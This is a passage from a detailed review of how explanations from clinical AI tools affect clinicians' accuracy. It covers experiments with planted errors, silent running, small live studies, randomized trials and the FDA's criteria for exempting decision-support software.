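| List of five diagnoses, with reasons | 30 | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the plain output by 7.2 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 14.2. But the researchers generated each format with a different prompt, and the AI diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly with the step-by-step prompt. Some of the 7.2 points probably came from better answers rather than from the explanation.

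Spitzer and colleagues tested in two ways whether differences in the AI's correctness explained the step-by-step group's higher accuracy. When they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step group was 94.0% accurate and the plain group 89.6%, a difference that was no longer significant. The restricted comparison is fairer but has fewer cases. A better design would set the AI's diagnosis before generating the formats, so that every group gets the same answer.

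The researchers believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when the AI was wrong. Their figures show a benefit over the list of five, but no clear benefit over the plain output. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same answer as the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25.0% or 30.6% with the plain output, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct. With the list, they gave the AI's first answer in 63.3% or 80.0% of cases.

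When the AI's diagnosis was right, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 90.8% of cases where its step-by-step reasoning was sound and 94.0% where the reasoning was flawed. If they had been checking the steps closely, the flaws should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. These figures come from few cases, and the radiologists gave no unaided answers, so a match may mean that they already agreed with the AI. The study is good evidence that the format of the output matters, but much weaker evidence of why it matters.

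The plain output wasn't strictly a "score alone" condition either, since it often included a few lines of reasoning. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step format. The longer text may have helped simply by making radiologists think for longer. Adding a group that sees a neutral restatement of the case, matched in length to the explanation, would help separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the extra text.

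### Why the results differ

Some studies disagree because they measured different things. An explanation can raise the weight of advice, as in the SHAP comparison, without making clinicians more accurate. It can also improve their accuracy without them noticing. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists considered the formats about equally helpful, although the radiologists' accuracy differed between them.

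The kind of explanation probably matters too. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attributions such as heat maps were more often linked to better impressions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar examples or recognisable clinical concepts were associated with both better impressions and better decisions. This pattern fits the neurosurgeons' experience with colour maps. But the reviewers consider the evidence methodologically fragile, and the ultrasound explanations used examples and had no clear benefit.

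In the ultrasound study, the average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate and then to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second drop could be due to chance. Results varied widely between clinicians. With the explanation, two clinicians' errors shrank by about seven days, while two others' grew by more than four. One of the two who got worse said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. The clinicians usually date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, so both the task and the explanation were unfamiliar to them.

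*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reported a more favourable result. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists, averaged over patients with and without melanoma, rose from 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7% with an explanation added (p = 0.013). But only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time. Explanations seem to have helped on average, but a hospital with five dermatologists could easily see no benefit.

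The room for improvement also varies. Once the neurosurgeons had seen the prediction, they were on average almost as accurate as the AI, and they could do much better only by recognising its mistakes. Explanations that merely persuade people to follow the AI work well when it is much better than its users and they are reluctant to follow it. Such explanations don't help a clinician who already follows the AI, and they do harm when its answer is worse than hers. Researchers should therefore report the accuracy of the clinicians alone and of the AI alone beside every result.

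### What the extra time buys

Reading an explanation on the ward takes time away from other work. In the radiology trial, the step-by-step text was more than three times as long as the average case description. At 240 words a minute, its 126 extra words would take about half a minute to read, a long time for an emergency physician who spends about a minute on the whole record. The radiologists had no time limit, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have benefited from the longer text if they had been in a hurry.

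Other explanations added little time. The ultrasound clinicians took 19.6 seconds per image with explanations and 17.2 without, and the intensive care doctors' times hardly differed between conditions. A small difference can also mean that people barely looked at the explanation, so the software should log how long the explanation was on the screen.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, measured time as an outcome. Eight professionals marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. They worked alone, with an AI that showed only its results, or with one that also showed explanations. The AI's help was available either from the start or as a check after they had finished. When used as a check, the AI with explanations improved the typical scorer's detection of individual events by about 30% over the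 AI without them. But explanations and late checks both added time, and most of the scorers preferred having the AI from the start. The scorers were judged against the same reference standard used to train the AI, which favours anyone who follows the AI.

Researchers can express the trade-off as minutes per additional right answer. If the AI output in the invented example took 45 seconds to read, 200 judgments would take an extra 150 minutes. With a net gain of 18 right answers, that is a little over eight minutes of a clinician's time for each additional right answer. The same calculation for the explanation alone should include only the time and right answers it adds beyond those from the score. If the explanation takes 20 seconds per patient and adds one right answer in 200, clinicians spend 67 minutes reading explanations for that one additional right answer.

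Clinicians might judge better if they spent the time it takes to read an AI explanation on reading more of the record instead. To test this, researchers can give every group the same total time and let clinicians without AI spend all of it on the record. If the group with the explanation still does better, extra time can't be the reason.

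## Testing with wrong scores and misleading explanations

If the AI is nearly always right, a clinician who believes everything it shows will look like an excellent judge. Suppose a doctor assesses 80% of patients correctly on her own and the model assesses 90% correctly. If she copies every score, her accuracy on the test rises by 10 percentage points, even though she would never notice a mistake by the model.

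This model makes too few errors for researchers to study. If 12 clinicians each judge 20 cases with it, they will see 24 wrong scores in total. If they would have been right on their own in 60% of those cases, a wrong score could change a right answer to a wrong one in only about 14 judgments. If they kept the right answer in seven of those 14, the 95% interval for the true rate at which they keep it would run from about 25% to 75%.

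Some studies include no AI errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice to keep the study short, and lists this as a limitation. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, experts judged five cases that a model of Alzheimer's disease had classified correctly. They accepted both the prediction and the reasons for it in 71% of their responses, but someone who accepted everything would have reached 100%.

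### Where the errors come from

Researchers can use cases that the model actually got wrong. Before their experiment on sepsis treatment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested their AI on the records of 6,928 past patients. Its recommendations improved on the original decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases, so they gave physicians those cases. Such errors are realistic, but they tend to occur in patients whom clinicians also find difficult, as with the half-wrong lists in Harada and colleagues' trial.

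Which AI outputs count as natural errors also depends on the answer key. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants judged medical images with an AI's help. Over-reliance was 15.6% by the original labels but 7.8% by an independent standard, which covered fewer of the images. By the independent standard, every case of over-reliance was a participant accepting the AI's failure to detect disease. The AI raised no false alarms in those images, so participants weren't necessarily better at resisting them.

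A second method is to build a model that fails consistently for one kind of patient, for example by giving everyone over 80 a high risk of pneumonia. Real models can fail this way, and an attentive clinician might notice the pattern. The results apply mainly to the bias the researchers chose.

The third method is to alter the output by hand. He and colleagues made faulty explanations for 10 insulin cases by shuffling the shares assigned to the inputs, and didn't tell the clinicians. Experts checked that no shuffled explanation matched a plausible but rare clinical situation. This check keeps the faulty explanations clearly wrong, but it may make them easier to spot than a real model's errors.

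A wrong risk score is harder to define than a wrong diagnosis. A well-calibrated score of 72% isn't wrong just because the patient turns out not to have pneumonia. The wrong scores that researchers plant in the test therefore have to contradict the evidence. For the invented pneumonia patient, researchers could show 8% instead of 72%, which a doctor could question after reading the nurse's note about thick secretions. Two clinicians with unlimited time should agree that the record doesn't support the altered score. Some planted scores should be too high and others too low, because missing an illness and diagnosing one the patient doesn't have are different mistakes.

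Some clinicians should also see each case with a right score, and others should see it with a wrong one. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* used 18 right and 6 wrong recommendations for chest X-rays, but each X-ray always came with the same recommendation. The paper acknowledges that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of a wrong recommendation from the effect of the image's difficulty.

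### Right and wrong scores, right and wrong reasons

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, sorted AI output by whether the advice was right and whether the explanation was mostly correct. The table gives their names for the four combinations and the question each one answers.

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Score right** | Convincing: do clinicians accept good advice? | Confusing: does a bad reason make them reject a right score? |
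| **Score wrong** | Misleading: does good-looking evidence make them accept a wrong score? | Revealing: does a bad reason help them catch a wrong score? |

The "misleading" combination is the biggest problem for snippets, because the snippet can be true. Suppose a patient has fluid overload, but the model gives him a 72% risk of pneumonia and shows "thick yellow secretions", copied exactly from the night nurse's note. A doctor who opens the note will find the line there, so she can catch the error only by weighing the line against the rest of the record. In the "revealing" combination, the snippet might give a history of pneumonia when the note records that doctors had ruled it out, and a doctor who opened the note would see the mistake.

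Kayser and colleagues call an explanation correct if its clinical facts are right, whether or not it is faithful to the model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. An explanation that listed the visit would be faithful, and the score might well be right for that patient, but the model could fail in a hospital with different visiting habits. Researchers should therefore ask clinicians both what they think of this patient's risk and whether they would report a problem with the model.

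For both rows of the table, a comparison group should see the score alone.

### How many errors to plant

Kayser and colleagues made the AI wrong in 30% of cases. It was wrong in 25% of cases in the X-ray study and in a third of cases in a simulation described below. Including more wrong scores makes the results more precise. In the earlier example, giving each clinician five wrong scores instead of two would leave about 36 useful judgments, narrowing the interval around a rate of 50% to about 34% to 66%.

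Clinicians who see many errors during a test become suspicious and will then catch more of them than they would at work. They will probably also reject more good advice. If a tool is wrong in one case in ten on the ward, it is hard to justify a test in which much more than a quarter of the scores are wrong.

Presenting the cases in random order helps to show whether clinicians grow more suspicious during the session. If they resist the AI's errors more often late in the session than early on, or accept fewer correct scores, the test itself is changing their behavior. Starting with a few cases that the AI scores correctly gives clinicians some reason to trust it before it makes an error.

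A general warning that the AI can be wrong probably won't spoil the test. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026) had 186 medical students judge three vignettes and found that this kind of warning didn't work.

In the simulation, the experimenters told physicians that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively, which is what many hospitals could truthfully tell their staff.

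### Debriefing

Planting errors deceives clinicians, so researchers have to correct the deception afterwards. The intensive care simulation ended with a full debriefing, in which physicians learned that the recommendations were synthetic, so that the experience would not affect their view of real systems. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which also used deception, gave participants another explicit chance to withdraw their consent.

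Researchers should also explain each planted error to the clinician, including any false medical claim, since students in particular may have learned it as fact. If colleagues have yet to take part, researchers may have to wait until the last session to give the details, with the ethics committee's agreement. A hospital that plans to introduce the model should tell staff the model's real error rate, since they may otherwise remember the one from the test.

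### A biased model for patients who can't breathe

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 American states. Each clinician read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two vignettes had no AI prediction, to set a baseline, and six had one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

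At baseline, about 73% of the clinicians' diagnostic assessments were correct. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by about 9 points with them. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

With explanations, the standard model's gain would roughly cancel out the biased model's loss if the bias affected about a third of patients (4.4 / 13.4). Above that share, the system would do more harm than good. If the bias affected one patient in ten, average accuracy would still rise by about 3 points, but a hospital that looked only at the average would miss that the same group of patients kept getting worse diagnoses.

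Two vignettes per clinician are enough to estimate a baseline for the group but not for any one clinician. The study also can't show which clinicians abandoned a correct answer.

### Text against heat maps

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images: 20 with the AI's finding alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Participants said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. They believed they were using four different AI models, but one classifier produced all the findings. Three radiologists had rated each explanation's correctness on a seven-point scale.

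The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy when averaged over all the cases, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues analysed the cases with right and wrong advice separately.

- When the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 7.3 points less accurate than those with both kinds and 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps.
- When the advice was wrong but the written explanation was mostly correct, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.
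- When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations did better than heat maps by 6.6 points, because participants still tended to agree.
- When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, text and heat map together beat no explanation by 6.3 points.

Written explanations therefore made people more likely to agree with the AI, which helped or harmed them depending on whether it was right. The paper calls the resulting over-reliance severe, but the difference was modest. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with written explanations and 63.8% with the other displays. They also gave no judgments without the AI's help, so some of that agreement was probably their own opinion.

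Participants nevertheless preferred the text. They also thought the model with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the model with text, though the two were equally accurate. Decisions took 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map alone and about 43 with text, with or without a heat map.

### Misleading explanations for medical students

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. All the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct explanations, and one saw misleading explanations, which often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion. The figures below come from a news report by Solan (2026).

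| | No explanation | Correct | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the AI's planted one | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Mean confidence, out of 3 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Both kinds of explanation made students more confident, even when their answers were wrong. With misleading explanations, students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so their confidence didn't show which answers were wrong.

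The trial shows that a false explanation can strongly steer people who don't know the answer. Students given misleading explanations chose the planted wrong option about 64% of the time (70% of the 91% of questions they got wrong), compared with about 20% for students given no explanation. But the students knew very little to begin with. The control group got almost exactly 20% of the questions right, which is what guessing would have produced if each question had five options.

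The tiny benefit of correct explanations is harder to understand. Students who followed false explanations so readily should have followed correct ones too, and their accuracy would then have risen far above 23%. Perhaps the false explanations pointed more clearly to one option. Until we know whether they did, the trial is weak evidence for Teng and colleagues' broader conclusion that the harm from false explanations is more robust than the benefit from correct ones.

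### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* put 38 physicians in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by an experimenter. Each physician prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing an AI's recommended doses. Four recommendations, always including the first, were safe, and two were unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both drugs. Each patient appeared with safe advice for some physicians and unsafe advice for others, which avoids the X-ray study's problem.

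Physicians said that if the system had been about to give the drugs automatically, they would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. That would have let through about 13 of 76 unsafe recommendations. The abstract's higher figure of 92% also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion, but the 29% it is compared with doesn't. Counted the same way, the figure for safe recommendations would be at least 36%, because physicians asked for a senior opinion after 36% of them. They had also asked for one in 40% of cases before seeing any AI output.

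For one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. A test in which clinicians work alone at a screen would miss this kind of influence.

Half of the physicians also supplied usable eye-tracking data. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19 physicians who are almost certainly the same people. The suite, the six patients and the number of men with gaze data (13) all match, the gaze counts are nearly identical, and each paper refers to the other as its companion. The two papers should therefore count as one experiment.

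The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with a mean of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase went to the recommendation. The four explanations beside it got a mean of 94 fixations each with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. According to the larger paper, physicians also didn't look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice.

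This could mean that physicians recognised a dangerous dose at once and did not need to investigate. It is little evidence about whether explanations can expose errors, because each patient's explanations were identical for safe and unsafe advice and so could not help a physician tell the two apart. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a better design with six conditions, crossing safe and unsafe advice with good, poor and absent explanations.

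The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, and the physicians had no time pressure. Those in the eye-tracking group took a mean of 5.4 minutes per patient. More physicians would probably miss subtler errors under a three-minute limit.

### How far the results carry over

Jabbour and colleagues' result may reflect the weakness of heat maps, which show which part of an image influenced a model's output but not how. Jabbour, quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, says that much remains to be done to develop better explanation tools. But when the advice was wrong, Kayser and colleagues' participants did worse with text explanations than with heat maps. Richer explanations can also be more persuasive, so developers who replace heat maps still need to test the replacement with planted errors.

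Teng and colleagues' trial tested students who hadn't begun their main clinical rotations, which is a strong objection to applying its results to clinicians. But Jabbour and colleagues' study tested practising clinicians, and their accuracy fell by 11 points. Experience may still protect people on some tasks. The primary care physicians in the dermatology trial lost little accuracy when the AI was wrong, though their accuracy was already low.

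The hardest objection to answer is that judging an image differs from judging a risk score based on a record. A doctor who doubts a finding on an X-ray can look again in seconds, but she has to find the right report before she can check a score based on 26 of them. Errors may therefore be harder to catch in records, although a record also offers more independent clues that something is wrong. The simulation used charts and handover notes, but its AI recommended doses rather than estimating a probability.

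### Planting false snippets

There is little direct evidence on snippets. Clinicians in the study by McInerney and colleagues rated some hallucinated snippets as useful, but neither that study nor the one by Chanda and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to true or false evidence for the same case. None of the planted-error studies here tested snippets beside a risk score under a time limit.

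Such a test is feasible. Suppose 20 clinicians each judge 24 intensive care cases: 15 with a right score and true snippets, and three with each of the other three combinations. A quarter of the scores would be wrong. With the versions rotated between clinicians, each combination with an error would get 60 judgments. At five minutes per case, each clinician would need two hours, probably in two sessions. A second group of 20 would see the scores without snippets.

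The false snippets should resemble errors that real software makes, such as citing a finding that has since resolved or a diagnosis that doctors had ruled out. The test should also include snippets that are true but one-sided, since opening the source note won't expose them. The software should log whether clinicians open the source note before their second estimate. If they rarely do, a link to the note offers little protection against false snippets.

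## From test cases to the ward

In a test, a clinician judges one patient at a time on a screen, and her mistakes harm nobody. She uses the AI for an hour or two, whereas on the ward she would use it for months. Good results with test cases are therefore a reason to continue testing under more realistic conditions, in an order that exposes few patients to the system until it is better understood.

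### What test cases leave out

Interruptions are the most obvious omission from the tests described so far, most of which let clinicians finish one case before starting the next. The doctor who gets the pneumonia alert at six in the morning may have to leave for another patient and act on the score 20 minutes later, when she no longer remembers which snippet she doubted.

Some of what test cases leave out makes clinicians look worse than they are, because on the ward they can also examine the patient and ask the nurse how the night went.

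Colleagues can also make AI errors harder to resist. A junior doctor quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) expected AI output to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over someone's gut feeling. Responsibility may have the same effect. A doctor who overrides a high score and is wrong may have to defend that decision to a review board, so she may order a test she considers pointless. She faces no such consequences when she overrides a score in a study.

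### Trust after the first weeks

Repeated use is the hardest of these conditions to reproduce in a test. Rahman reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, who looked at a prototype that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Rahman concludes that explanations are critical for initial trust but matter less as clinicians become familiar with a tool and see that its predictions are accurate. Eleven of the 14 said their trust would depend on such experience.

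None of them had such experience with AI. Eleven had used decision support that did not involve AI, and three had used no computerised decision support at all. They were therefore predicting that explanations would become less important, and the study did not measure whether this happens. The prediction is still plausible, since few people keep reading the reasons for advice that is usually right.

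The clinicians also saw two explanation methods give different reasons for the same alert. This didn't trouble them much, as long as the alert was right. But the researchers chose only examples with correct predictions, so the interviews can't show whether an odd explanation would have helped anyone notice a false alarm.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Adde and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study of clinicians and developers designing a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. The clinicians came to trust the system when they could check its predictions against their own assessments, and they did not need a detailed account of how it worked. This suggests that clinicians' trust depends on comparing the prediction with their own judgment, which an explanation may or may not make easier.

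If clinicians stop reading explanations over time, a test on new users will overstate how much protection explanations provide. A model can become less accurate after a year, for example because the laboratory has changed one of its tests, and by then nobody may be reading the explanations. Researchers can check for this decline in attention by giving the same staff a new set of test cases with planted errors after three months of use. If the staff catch fewer errors than they did at the start, familiarity is a likely cause.

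### Practising clinicians in a quiet office

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a system that three Chinese hospital departments already use. It shows how a patient's risk has changed across visits and which inputs mattered most, along with a summary written by a language model. Thirteen nephrology clinicians judged dialysis patients' risk of death within a year, and three obstetrics clinicians judged the risk of preterm birth. Each assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain digital summary, in an order that varied between clinicians.

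The title calls this a "real-world user study", and it did test practising clinicians on real records. But it reproduced no other ward conditions, and each session took place in a quiet office with a researcher present.

| | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case, 12 clinicians | 113 | 118 |
| Seconds per case, 9 seniors | 114 | 132 |
| Seconds per case, 3 juniors | 111 | 75 |
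| Accuracy, 8 clinicians | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy, 5 seniors | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy, 3 juniors | 73.3% | 60.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The juniors were about 32% faster with AICare, but there were only three of them. Each judged five cases per condition, and their combined score fell from 11 right answers out of 15 to nine. The overall gain of 10 percentage points means four more right answers out of 40.

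The label "junior" is also doubtful. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as clinicians with up to five years of experience, but their list of participants shows only one such clinician among the eight in the accuracy comparison. The numbers are consistent if they counted two nurses with 11 to 15 years of experience as juniors. In that case, the comparison is partly between nurses and doctors, and is weak evidence about the effect of inexperience.

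(There is a second inconsistency. The model's reported results on the ten test cases are possible only if three of the patients died, yet the description of the cases lists five deaths for that hospital and three for the other nephrology department.)

The results on clinicians' experience and behaviour were clearer. Clinicians reported a lower workload with AICare (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their assessments (p = 0.018). Screen recordings showed that seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as seniors challenging the model's logic, but the seniors could also have found the chart confusing, and several clinicians complained that it was cluttered. Higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is a reason for caution before using such a system on a busy ward.

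### Four steps

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside simulation | Whether clinicians catch planted errors amid interruptions and colleagues' opinions | How often the model makes such errors |
| Silent running | Accuracy on the hospital's current patients, and whether the score would have added to what staff knew | How clinicians respond to the score |
| Small supervised live study | Whether staff use the system as intended, and early safety problems | Whether patients do better |
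| Randomized trial | Whether patients do better | Usually, which part of the system made the difference |

Simulation comes before live use because researchers can't ethically show false scores for real patients. The earlier simulation with unsafe drug doses included a nurse who argued with the physician. A simulation of risk scores could add a ringing phone, a second deteriorating patient and a senior colleague who has already accepted the score.

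### Silent running

In silent running, the hospital runs the model on current patients' data but hides its output from the people treating them. This tests what can't be tested on past records, such as whether laboratory results arrive in time for the score to be useful. It also gives a less distorted measure of accuracy than live use, because once doctors act on a score, a patient whose pneumonia they prevent counts as a false alarm.

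*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a typical example. Over six months in 2024, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London used a model to predict length of stay for 1,052 admissions and stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. The researchers then compared the predictions with the children's actual stays.

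That design measures only the model. To compare the model with clinicians, researchers have to collect clinicians' predictions at the same time, as *Machine learning versus physicians' prediction of acute kidney injury* did in intensive care. At admission, on the first morning and after 24 hours, physicians who had not seen the model's output predicted whether the patient would develop moderate or severe kidney injury within a week, gave the likelihood as a percentage, and said how confident they were. The researchers accepted answers from one hour before the model's prediction to three hours after it. This window makes the study easier to run, but a physician who answers three hours after the model may have seen new results.

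Asking clinicians for their own predictions also shows how many alerts would have given them new information. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that clinicians often complain about alerts for patients they already know are at risk. Suppose a silent model raises 100 alerts, 40 of them correct, and the doctors had already rated pneumonia as likely in 30 of those 40 patients. Only the other 10 correct alerts would have been useful, so the system would have produced six false alarms for each useful alert. Counting all 40 correct alerts as useful would have lowered that figure to 1.5.

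The explanations can run silently too. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes software at Amsterdam's university hospital that calculates a risk for each cardiology outpatient every morning and returns it with the five most influential inputs. Researchers could test whether a sample of such stored explanations is faithful. They could also compare snippets with the source notes to learn how often the software produces false ones, and so which kinds of error to plant in a simulation.

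Few silent trials go this far. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians on site had established about the patient. Human interaction with the system also received relatively little attention. Silent trials have no formal guideline, which one of the reviewers calls "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

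The silent period has to be long enough to include a useful number of cases. If a unit admits 100 ventilated patients a month and 10% develop pneumonia, it needs five months to collect 50 cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review that sets out a similar sequence of steps, recommends locking the model before the silent period starts. Otherwise, the results may come from several versions of the model, none of which is the one the hospital goes on to use.

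### A small live study

Next, a few trained clinicians use the system for real patients, while a senior colleague reviews their decisions the same day and can stop the study. The usual standard for reporting this step is DECIDE-AI, a checklist of 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* after a consensus process with 151 experts.

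In the checklist, both clinicians and patients count as study participants. Under the version reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers should describe the intended users, how the system will fit into the patient's care, how many users took part and which human factors the researchers evaluated. Other items cover how the researchers recruited and trained the users, how often the users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice and whether the system changed their minds. Researchers should also report how usable the system was and how users' performance changed as they learned to use it.

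DECIDE-AI has no item on whether users can interpret the output or whether they trust the system. According to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, the experts considered both but left out interpretability because a system's clinical value may not depend on it, and trust because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it. Both reasons are fair, but without these items a study could follow the checklist and not record whether anyone looked at an explanation.

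Researchers who care about explanations need to add that record themselves. For each alert, the software can log:

- when the score appeared, and whether a note or order already showed that someone suspected the condition;
- whether the clinician opened the explanation, for how long, and whether she opened the source note;
- what she did next, with a short reason if she overrode the score;
- what happened to the patient.

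Plotting the share of explanations opened each week would test the expectation that clinicians lose interest in them as they become familiar. A falling share isn't necessarily bad if clinicians still open the explanations for surprising scores, but it is a bad sign if they open them just as rarely when a score contradicts their own view.

To test whether explanations help, researchers can make them available for a random half of the alerts. They can't learn this by comparing patients whose doctors opened an explanation with the other patients, because doctors are more likely to open one when they are unsure. The patients whose explanations are opened will therefore be harder to diagnose and may do worse.

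Different professions may need separate analyses. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung) describes a prototype with brief warnings on the first screen and detailed explanations on a second. Four physicians found the second screen useful, while four intensive care nurses found it too detailed. These are opinions from two small groups, but they suggest that a low overall rate of opening explanations could mean that one profession uses them and another doesn't.

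### A randomized trial

Only a trial that measures patient outcomes can show that a system improves care. Early warning scores, an earlier tool for flagging deteriorating patients, often fail to improve outcomes once hospitals introduce them, according to *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*.

A doctor who sees scores for half her patients may start to judge the others differently, so researchers often assign whole units, rather than individual patients, to have scores or not. In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit starts without the system and the units switch to it at different times. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* is a protocol for such a trial in six general medicine units of an American hospital, using a model that calculates a deterioration score every 15 minutes.

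Assigning units also doesn't fully solve the problem at that hospital, because nurses spend most of the day in one unit but physicians do rounds in several. A physician could see alerts in one unit and carry the habits they create into another. Physicians mostly use mobile devices and nurses use computers on carts, so an explanation that one group can read may be too small for the other.

Testing the explanation separately requires a third group that sees the score alone, which makes a trial very large. Suppose the score reduces deaths from 10% to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, before allowing for similarities among patients in the same unit. If the explanation then lowers deaths from 8% to 7.5%, detecting that further reduction would require about 45,000 per group. For most hospitals, it makes more sense to test the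 whole system on patient outcomes and the explanation on a measure closer to the decision, such as how often doctors treat patients who turn out not to have pneumonia.

This step also has reporting guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that SPIRIT-AI covers a trial's plan and CONSORT-AI its final report, including the skills users need and an analysis of the system's errors.

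### What the FDA asks

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients is generally a medical device, but the law exempts some decision support for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the regulator's current guidance on the exemption. It is final but not binding. The version of 29 January replaced one issued on 6 January, and the consultancy page Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. To be exempt, software has to meet all four criteria:

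1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as laboratory results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

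A pneumonia model that uses single laboratory values and the text of an X-ray report could meet the first criterion. It would not meet that criterion if it analysed the X-ray itself or continuous readings from the ventilator.

Urgency is a bigger obstacle. In one example in the guidance, software predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for it. But if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA oversight. An alert for deterioration within hours looks much more like the 24-hour prediction.

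Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA's 2026 revision moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, but still did not define when a decision is "time critical". According to CITI Program's summary, the FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions lack the time to review the basis for a recommendation. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how far the software automates the decision.

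This is close to what a time-limited test measures, but showing that clinicians can catch errors in three minutes probably wouldn't win a developer an exemption for an urgent alert, because the exemption depends on what the software is for and how its makers designed it. The results would still be useful in an application to market the software as a device.

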